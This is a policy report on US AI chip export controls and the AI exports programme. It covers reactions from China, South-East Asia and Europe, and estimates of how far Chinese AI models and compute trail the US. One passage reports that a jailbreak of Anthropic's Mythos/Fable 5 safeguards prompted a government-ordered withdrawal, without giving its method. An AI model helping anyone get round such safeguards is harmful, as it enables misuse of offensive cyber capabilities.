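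Nvidia's chips for China show how the controls expanded. Officials wrote the October 2022 limits with frontier model training in mind, and Nvidia adapted its chips to comply. When the 2023 rule restricted those chips too, the company made the H20, which can do less than a third as much arithmetic per second as the H100. (ITIF calls the two chips comparable, which is true only of some specifications, such as memory.) The H20 was very good at running trained models, and in April 2025 the government stopped those sales as well, so Nvidia had lost the Chinese market for two expensive redesigns.

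Officials can fairly answer that each new limit responded to a chip that defeated the purpose of the last one. Triolo replies that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis of the 2022 rules, and that supporters still can't say how the rules improved security. He also disputes one of the security case's main examples, saying there is no evidence that DeepSeek directly supports the Chinese government. Anthropic says the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models. Both claims could be true, since a military can download an open-weight model without its developer's help.

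He lists harms beyond lost revenue. American companies had to pull staff out of Chinese chip plants, so they know less about what those plants can do. China also retaliated, he says, by requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements, which are used in missile guidance systems and many other products. China imposed that requirement on 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so chip controls were at most part of the cause.

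Triolo would replace fixed thresholds with a sliding scale that rises as chips improve, keeping China roughly the same distance behind. Under a fixed limit, the gap between what China may buy and what Americans use widens with every new generation of chips. He suggests counting only Nvidia's Rubin generation, due in late 2026, or the later Feynman generation as cutting-edge. That would apparently put the B200, which is too powerful for the January 2026 rule, below the line. Someone who wants a lead of one or two years could accept such a scale, but not someone who thinks a particular level of capability is dangerous, because China would still reach that level later.

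### The American AI Exports Program

The US government also promotes exports, for reasons similar to Huang's. In Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025, Trump told the Commerce Department to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. A department official said the aim was to have global AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values".

The Department of Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* lists what a "full-stack" package contains: chips and servers, AI models and security software, systems for preparing data, and cloud and networking services. A ministry with few engineers can buy the whole package at once. Bundling also leaves fewer openings for Chinese suppliers, since a country that has bought only American chips might still run Chinese models on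 them.

Consortia of companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026. That was three times what officials had expected, and some worried that the Commerce and State Departments lacked the staff to carry out the work, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 consortia in what was by then called the American SI Exports Program. American diplomats will show foreign governments a "menu" of the consortia's packages, and the consortia receive faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek help with a single deal without offering every layer.

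The remote-access rule came out one day before the 33 names, so Commerce was tightening controls on chip exports and promoting AI exports in the same week. The two policies are compatible if Washington wants foreigners to use American AI on its terms. They also reinforce each other, because a faster licence review is worth more when more countries need a licence.

It is less clear that the programme will produce exports that would not have happened anyway. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urged the administration to treat it as economic statecraft rather than simply approve deals that industry would pursue regardless. For example, Salesforce, an American business software company, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so including it in the programme may add little. The packages on offer will also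 produce no exports unless somebody buys them.

The largest sales may come from separate negotiations. In November 2026, Washington agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

### The split in the administration

Supporters of the commercial case have won some big decisions. Triolo writes that Huang and Sacks persuaded Trump in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to China, but that by late February 2026 officials had not approved any exports under the conditions they attached. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Huang had largely convinced Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling weaker chips keeps China dependent and discourages it from developing alternatives.

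Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tougher action. They pressed for curbs on companies that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, above all Singapore-based Megaspeed. Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November, but Lutnick resisted, warning that it "will start a trade war with China". Caputo and Curi got this account from six unnamed sources. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about it.

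This is the background to the odd announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written Commerce's November rule. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, told Waldvogel and colleagues that the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". Within hours, Trump told reporters that he understood both sides, adding, "You can't say either is wrong or right". China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

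Lutnick's reported objection was about relations with Beijing, and one can share it without accepting any of Huang's claims about software or research budgets. One can also favour licensed H200 sales and still want Megaspeed investigated. A difficulty for Huang is that the revenue and lock-in arguments apply equally to smuggled and legal chips.

### Which companies gain and lose

The companies making this case profit from the sales. According to Hendrix's transcript, Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of "boosting the profits of his company by putting America's national security at risk". Huang's interest in the sales is a good reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't determine whether they are true. The same applies to Anthropic's interest in keeping the controls.

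Companies in the industry have different interests. Chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD want as many permitted buyers as possible. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries hurts them directly, and Nvidia halted shipments to South-East Asia within days. American cloud companies are exempt from it, so a Malaysian business that can't find a local supplier may well rent from one of them. But the cloud companies now need a licence to supply large Chinese customers from data centres abroad.

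Server makers build the chips into computers, usually at much thinner margins. They can replace a lost Malaysian customer if an American cloud company orders the same machines for the same city. But large cloud companies often order directly from contract manufacturers in Taiwan, so a server brand that depends on smaller foreign buyers could lose the sales.

Chips are a cost for AI developers. If Nvidia sells fewer to China, these developers face weaker Chinese competitors and may get their own chips sooner. They also have reason to be less enthusiastic than Huang about open models, because Nvidia earns money when anyone runs a free model on its chips, while a company that sells access to a closed model may lose a customer.

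The sharpest conflict is between chip designers and the firms that make chipmaking machines. ITIF wants to relax the limits on chips but keep those on the most advanced machines, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". That would help Nvidia but hurt toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, which Triolo thinks can't stay viable without China. He argues that every Chinese plant that can't buy foreign tools helps Chinese toolmakers develop, and some of them already compete with American ones abroad. ITIF makes the same argument about chips, but it expects the machines to remain a serious bottleneck in the near term, though it accepts that China may eventually get around some of these barriers.

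## The case for access: affected governments, researchers and cyber defenders

Huang and his opponents in Washington are arguing about what is best for the United States, but those the controls affect elsewhere have other concerns. China objects to being the target. Governments in South-East Asia and Europe dislike depending on decisions that a foreign government can reverse at any time. Cyber defenders worry that flaws in widely used software will go unfixed if only some countries' experts have the best tools. These are separate complaints, and one can accept any of them without accepting the others.

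### China's charge of containment

Chinese officials responded to the remote-access rule on 17 November 2026, two days before it took effect. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the United States had "generalized the concept of national security" and interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The complaint is that Washington defines national security so broadly that it covers ordinary business, such as renting computers in Malaysia.

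In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accuses Washington of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries and of "long-arm jurisdiction", or applying American law to dealings between foreigners abroad. On this view, the military risk is a pretext for stopping a competitor from catching up.

The commerce ministry asked for talks and threatened countermeasures only if Washington persisted. Both ministries said the rule went against understandings between the two countries, though neither said which ones. The commerce ministry had made nearly the same complaint in June 2026 about an earlier American move to close "loopholes", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026).

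These official answers focus on the harm and don't mention self-reliance. State media do argue that the controls encourage it. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) advertises a commentary with the headline "Higher walls, stronger innovation". If a foreign government can cut off the supply of chips at any time, a country has a reason to make its own, even if they are worse and cost more. But the claim that the controls make China stronger is in some tension with the claim that they do serious damage. Both could be true if the damage comes first and the benefit years later, though a government that was sure of the benefit would have less reason to protest.

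The security camp's best reply is that a government trying to contain China would restrict more. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell China chips as good as the H200. The November rule exempts recommendation software, and BIS says the rule is meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits. China also accepts export controls in principle, since it proposed its own in October.

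The concern about military use has some basis. On 12 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, known for its defence research, had bought several H200s despite the controls. Mao Ning, another ministry spokesperson, replied that she was unaware of the situation and that China opposed the suppression of its institutions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

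That is a good answer to the claim that security is only a pretext, but it doesn't refute the charge of containment. Beijing is right about many American supporters of the controls, who say openly that they want a general lead in AI, which means holding back even Chinese companies that have no military customers.

### Depending on another country's licences

Third countries complain mostly that changing American rules make it hard to plan. A data centre takes years to finance and build. Suppose a company in the Malaysian state of Johor started on one in December 2024. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule put Malaysia under a national quota. In May 2025 Washington announced that it would not enforce the rule. Since 19 November 2026 the company has needed an American licence for every advanced AI chip it imports. It faced three different regimes in less than two years without changing its business.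 It can send comments to BIS, but it has no vote in the United States.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes recent American policy more bluntly than any of the affected governments, calling it "inconsistent and mercurial". The London think tank says the policy leaves supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan deeply uncertain about their plans. It advises middle powers to be careful about entrusting their security to AI systems they do not control, and to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded countries.

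South-East Asian ministers have been much more polite. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, said her government would work to ensure that legitimate businesses keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). She said Singapore and the United States still had a strong basis for cooperation, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep expanding in Singapore. A day later the two governments agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

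Malaysia's first reaction was to tell data centres to comply with the US chip rules. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said the rules would give investors "clear direction", contrary to the complaint that they are unpredictable. But he wanted Washington to clarify how the licences would work and what the rules meant for data centres that serve third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

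On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but he refused any condition that would stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The headline of the Straits Times report, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), is slightly misleading, because the condition he accepted is separate from the licence for AI chips. On 6 December he called the American restrictions "quite worrying", though under control for now, and said he was seeking a common position among South-East Asian governments, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He also said, "We are still negotiating", which probably explains much of his polite tone.

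Malaysia's response to a US blacklisting shows more about dependence than any of these speeches. On 24 November, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities. According to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Malaysia's trade ministry promptly had its investment agency tell data centre operators not to host the seven, lease them space or provide them with services.

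Supporters of the controls can argue that these governments are at least partly responsible for the licence requirement because they policed the trade badly. Megaspeed denies allegations that it sent more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its regional subsidiaries. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, who said her country did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China and would scrutinise data centres more closely. If diversion is the problem, a country can get off the list by stopping it.

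Singapore and Malaysia say they need help to do that. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. Johari said he had received no evidence that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips. He said "we cannot simply accuse" and asked for the shipping manifests.

It is harder to defend the exemption for buyers with American headquarters, which Singapore's ministries took care to mention in their joint statement (Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026)). Washington has more power over American companies than foreign ones, so the exemption makes some sense as a precaution. But it also puts Malaysian companies with clean records at a disadvantage and will make the region rely even more on American firms.

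Chatham House criticises the controls but would add to them rather than abolish them. Under its plan, allies would agree to limit what people may ask advanced models to do, and at what scale, and to check who uses the models through the cloud. A foreign data centre might have more paperwork than it has now, but its government could have helped to write the rules.

### Europe and the Mythos model

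European buyers can still get chips fairly easily, so the argument for access there is more about models. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks petitioning for a place, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. The agency was admitted, but then in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and Fable 5, a version with safeguards that had been available to the public for three days. CEPS concludes that Europe is "queuing" for a technology it should be helping to shape, and that the US government can cut off access overnight.

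Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and a Finnish security company, blames Europe for its own exclusion. Her article for CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, calls keeping Europe out "a rational choice" and was apparently written before ENISA got access. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that places a model like Mythos on the European market faces risk assessments, outside scrutiny and possible fines of €15 million or 3% of its global turnover, whichever is higher. A closed preview may avoid all this. She adds that Washington no longer fully trusts its European allies, and that the EU has nothing like the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with secure procedures for testing models and close ties to its American counterpart.

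The British comparison is the strongest part of her case. UK AISI did test Mythos Preview, and found it completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. Her point about regulation is more speculative, because she infers Anthropic's motive from the law and quotes nobody at the company. Anthropic also put Fable 5 on general release soon afterwards anyway, though that model's safeguards would presumably have made it easier to defend to a European regulator.

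Neither point explains the June withdrawal, which was worldwide. A European testing laboratory would not have kept Fable 5 running. Washington's best defence is that it had to act fast. It cited a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), and if the danger was real, consulting 27 European governments first would have given attackers more time to use the jailbreak. This is a fair argument for acting first, but a weaker one for giving allies no say in what happens afterwards.

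### Why a fix in one country helps others

Cyber defenders argue that restricting the best tools by nationality reduces the number of people looking for flaws in software that most computers share. A phone in Jakarta and a phone in Boston have the same operating system, with the same flaws. If a researcher in either city finds a flaw and reports it, the manufacturer can send a fix to both phones, so it makes little difference to users where the researcher comes from.

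Suppose any one team has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw in a month. If ten teams search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If each team independently has a 10% chance of finding a given software flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is about 65% with ten teams and 96% with thirty. A country that shuts out twenty of the thirty because they are foreign therefore makes its own citizens less safe too. The real gap between the two figures is likely to be smaller, because teams that use the same model will tend to find the same flaws.

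Ilves adds that exclusion causes delay, because European agencies cannot help local operators close flaws if they don't know which ones AI systems are finding. She expects the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack to shrink to days or hours.

Wider access also helps attackers. If one of the thirty teams sells what it finds, or somebody steals its password, the model's searches serve criminals or a hostile state. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, and many organisations take weeks to install a patch after it comes out. The security camp therefore wants to give a new tool first to a few vetted companies whose software is widely used. The benefit, according to CEPS, is that if open-weight models lag about six months behind closed ones, defenders have that long to prepare before anyone can download the capability.

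Nationality is a crude way to decide whom to trust, but it is sometimes relevant. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, so even an honest engineer in Shanghai may be unable to keep a discovery from the state. This is a reason to treat China differently, but not to treat Portugal differently.

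Part of the defenders' argument also weakens their case for access. If a fix made anywhere protects everyone, Apple's use of Mythos protects iPhone owners in Lisbon, and Portugal loses less by not having access itself. It loses most on software that few others run, such as a national tax system or a hospital's records program, which big American companies have little reason to check. CEPS makes a similar point when it asks who counts as a defender. The early places it lists went to Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which could already afford good security.

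Most of the case for access concerns models. Chip controls matter less to defenders, because they need only an account to check code with a hosted model. The controls matter more to people who want to run an open-weight model on their own machines, including some university researchers.

### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight US policymakers should give to a loss in Malaysia. But every position described so far also depends on at least one of five factual questions.

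1. **Do the limits slow AI development in China, and by how much?** The security case needs a delay of at least several months. Chatham House thinks chips matter less than they did because developers gain so much from better algorithms and cheaper ways of running models, though it accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.
2. **How many restricted chips reach Chinese companies anyway?** Both camps cite smuggling, Chatham House as a reason not to rely on chip controls and BIS as a reason to extend them to five more countries. The number matters more than the fact that it happens. Ten thousand smuggled chips could transform one laboratory and barely change China's total.
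3. **Do the controls build up rivals?** Nvidia and Chinese state media both say yes, the first as a warning and the second as a boast. The right comparison is with the chip industry China would have built anyway, since Beijing wanted one long before 2022.
4. **What do the controls cost third countries?** Refused licences are only part of it. A project that no bank will fund because the rules might change never appears in the licensing statistics.
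5. **Do the controls hold back attackers more than defenders?** The answer may differ for chips and for models, and six months' warning is worth little to an organisation that takes a year to patch its systems.

Someone's answer to one of these questions also limits what they can consistently say about the others. Supporters who say that smugglers are sending China enormous numbers of chips have to explain how the controls can also have slowed China a great deal. Critics can't easily argue both that the controls are useless against China and that they forced Huawei to become a serious competitor.

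## Whether chip limits have slowed AI development in China

A chip shortage can make it harder for Chinese companies to train leading models, run them for many users, and sell computing services abroad. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025), Chris Miller, a Tufts University professor who writes about the chip industry, found that the controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. He also found that they might have made it harder for Chinese companies to serve the models at scale, and that they had kept those companies almost entirely out of the foreign market for AI infrastructure.

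Miller based the finding about model quality on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), on which Chinese and American models did about equally well. But he thought the gap might grow over the next year or two as American companies built much larger clusters of chips. Several groups have since measured the gap, and their estimates range from about six weeks to eleven months.

### How CAISI found a lag of eight months

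The US government's estimate comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested until then. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It used nine benchmarks in five fields:

| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
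|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
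| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model *i* an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and assumes that

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves task } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together by finding the values that best fit all the results, with equal weight for each of the five fields. Every 200 extra points on its ability scale triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

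DeepSeek's own results suggest that V4 is about level with Opus 4.6, a lag of only two months. The disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks, as the table shows. V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and is close on two more. It is 14 to 17 percentage points behind on the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which DeepSeek's technical report did not include.

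Two of the three tests use private questions, which makes them harder to game because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, but outsiders can't check the tests either. CAISI wrote PortBench itself, released the results before a full description of the test, and is part of a government with a stake in the result. It also ran every model through the same simple agent program, which may suit some models better than others, and it estimated V4's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it had set the model up correctly. For unfamiliar work, the estimate of eight months is probably closer to the truth than the estimate of two, though it depends heavily on the three tests.

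### Why other measures show a smaller gap

The 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). The previous edition based its percentages on scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the new figure has the same basis and the leading model has about 1,500 points, the gap is about 40 points. Under the site's scoring formula, voters would then prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

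Many of the questions people ask on such a site are easy for both models, so the votes partly reflect style. The percentage also means little, because zero on these scales is arbitrary. Calculated the same way, CAISI's scores would put V4 37% behind GPT-5.5, but adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 20% even though the models hadn't changed.

ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, estimated the AI gap between the US and China at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. The estimate fell by a third in a month, so it probably depends a lot on a single release, in this case GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

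How far Chinese models appear to trail US ones depends heavily on the choice of tests, as results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026, show. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks and the stronger Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks and none tested serious mathematics. The analyst found K3 about a month and a half behind the US frontier on a popular index that gives heavy weight to agents and short coding problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory much as CAISI does.

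Those lags measure how long ago an American company had a model as good as K3. They don't account for Mythos Preview, because K3 is nowhere near as capable. Another measure is how long Chinese developers will take to match the best American model. For Mythos Preview, scaling01 estimated about nine months if Moonshot or Z.ai kept up its recent pace, and eleven if Chinese models as a whole continued on their trend.

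Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Its separate comparison of the best open-weight models found an average lag of four months since January 2026, with a gap of 8 points. Epoch AI also found that the American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 8 points is closer to seven months. Companies release models in jumps, so the lag measured backward in time can still look short soon after a big American jump.

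The newest figures still differ. In October 2026, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported a record-low gap of about 3%. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. This warning comes from a news analysis, so it deserves less weight than a test like CAISI's. Most of the careful measurements made in 2026 fit a lag of four to eight months behind public American models.

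### How much compute China has

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The conversion leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it can overstate the performance of a chip that is weak in either.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much electricity the computers could use, and looked for blurred fan blades and water vapour to tell which buildings were running. Using Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, they concluded that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's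 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and is unlikely to catch up soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, well under a fifth of what Colossus 2 has today.

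Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, roughly a fivefold gap. The research organization RAND has put the American advantage in high-performance clusters at up to tenfold. The gap in new domestic supply is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

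Z.ai may have a much larger site than Horinger. In July 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reported that the company had finished a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Horinger uses 170 megawatts. At the same efficiency, a full gigawatt would power nearly 480,000 H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye searched widely for large Chinese sites and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which suggests that most of Z.ai's capacity was not yet running.

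These totals also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and apparently don't tell the US government either, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which predates the November 2026 rule.

Chinese developers say the shortage is real. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer that the company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", according to AI Frontiers. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, prompted by a leaked transcript of remarks by Liang, examines what DeepSeek could do with its reported compute. It also examines the Chinese delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that claim is true, Chinese developers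 can do large training runs without Nvidia chips. According to Epoch AI, they would still prefer to use Nvidia's, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, which makes training more expensive.

### What the compute gap predicts

A simple calculation turns a compute gap into a lag in time. Effective compute is the amount of processing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold a year and the follower always has 1/*k* as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown *k*-fold. After *L* years it has grown by a factor of *g* to the power *L*, so

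$$g^L = k \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If we assume, for illustration, that better algorithms triple what developers get out of each operation every year, then *g* is about 10.

| Comparison | *k* | Lag from hardware growth alone (*g* = 3.3) | Lag with better algorithms (*g* = 10) |
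|---|---|---|---|
| National totals | 5 | 16 months | 8 months |
| RAND's upper figure for clusters | 10 | 23 months | 12 months |
| Horinger and Colossus 2 | 14 | 27 months | 14 months |
| Huawei's and Nvidia's output | 25 | 32 months | 17 months |

Nearly all of these predicted lags are longer than the four to eight months that researchers have measured. The national totals predict a lag of eight months if algorithms improve as fast as assumed, but this matches the measurements partly by luck. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With that growth rate and the same assumption about algorithms, the predicted lag is almost ten months.

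National totals are a rough guide to how much compute goes into training, since companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. Another approach is to compare individual models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as many operations to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, released three months later, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. With *g* at 10, a 16-fold gap implies a lag of about 14 months. But OpenAI's o3 had passed Kimi K2 Thinking's score less than seven months before Kimi K2 Thinking was released, so Moonshot did as well as one would expect from a company with roughly four times its compute.

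Better efficiency can explain that result. A follower can read what the leaders have published and skip many experiments that failed elsewhere, and Chinese developers have had a strong reason to save compute. Distillation can also explain some of it, because it lets a developer benefit from the compute used to train another developer's model. Smuggled or rented chips can't explain it, because Epoch's estimate covers the training run wherever the chips were.

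Hidden chips matter more for the national comparison. When *g* is 10, doubling a country's compute shortens its lag by 3.6 months. If Chinese companies rented or smuggled in as many chips as the official totals show, a predicted lag of 12 months would fall to a little over eight months.

The formula also assumes that *k* stays constant. If American companies keep building faster than Chinese ones, *k* rises and the lag grows, as Miller thought it might.

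### Distillation and the allegations about it

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the best answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers. Distillation saves compute because the weaker model might otherwise have to attempt a hard task many times before producing a few good solutions to learn from.

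In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under the US controls. Anthropic has repeatedly said it traced distillation attempts to Chinese developers.

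The dates limit how much Fable 5 can explain. Moonshot announced K3 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and Washington's order kept Fable 5 offline for part of that time. Training a model of 2.8 trillion parameters takes much longer than that, so Moonshot must have done most of the work before Fable 5 came out. It could have used Fable 5's answers in the final stage of training, or distilled older Claude models over a longer period.

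The Decoder sees K3's uneven abilities as support for the allegation. K3 did much worse on offensive hacking than on general tasks, and Anthropic's safeguards block many hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few hacking examples to learn from. This is consistent with the allegation, but a simpler explanation is that Moonshot may have concentrated on the coding and agent skills that popular benchmarks measure, since none of the 35 benchmarks it published tested hacking.

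Nobody outside these companies knows how many months distillation saves. scaling01 found that Chinese developers' scores on one popular index had risen faster than American developers' scores since about autumn 2025, and listed distillation as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that catching up is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works.

### Running models at home and selling compute abroad

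Miller's evidence about serving models was mixed. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its API after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent's cloud business, suggested that the chip shortage could slow the adoption of AI or make it more expensive. But media reports said that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be sitting unused. Miller blamed this partly on state-owned companies that ran their data centres badly and may have bought chips for political reasons.

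Shilov's (2026) *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* reports that by September 2026 demand in China exceeded Huawei's supply, and the company shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide. Idle chips no longer look like the main problem. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to power some training.

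CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. This lower cost per answer doesn't show that chips are plentiful, because a company can charge little for each answer and still have too few chips to meet demand.

Chinese developers can avoid part of the effect of chip limits by releasing open-weight models, because foreign users supply the hardware to run them. CAISI, for example, ran V4 on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips in the cloud. Chip limits therefore do little to stop Chinese models from spreading abroad, though the developers may earn nothing when others run them.

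The controls have most clearly affected Chinese sales of computing services abroad. In 2025 Miller could find only one announced deal for Huawei chips outside China, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. Shilov's report suggests that Chinese companies have made little progress abroad since. Miller attributes the weak sales mostly to the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which limit how many chips Huawei can produce. The limits on Nvidia's sales probably also reduce exports by keeping Huawei's chips in demand in China.

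The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, estimated that if the United States sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and could use some of it to build competing data centres abroad. Three million H200s would have roughly 37 times the present capacity of Horinger.

### Separating the controls from everything else

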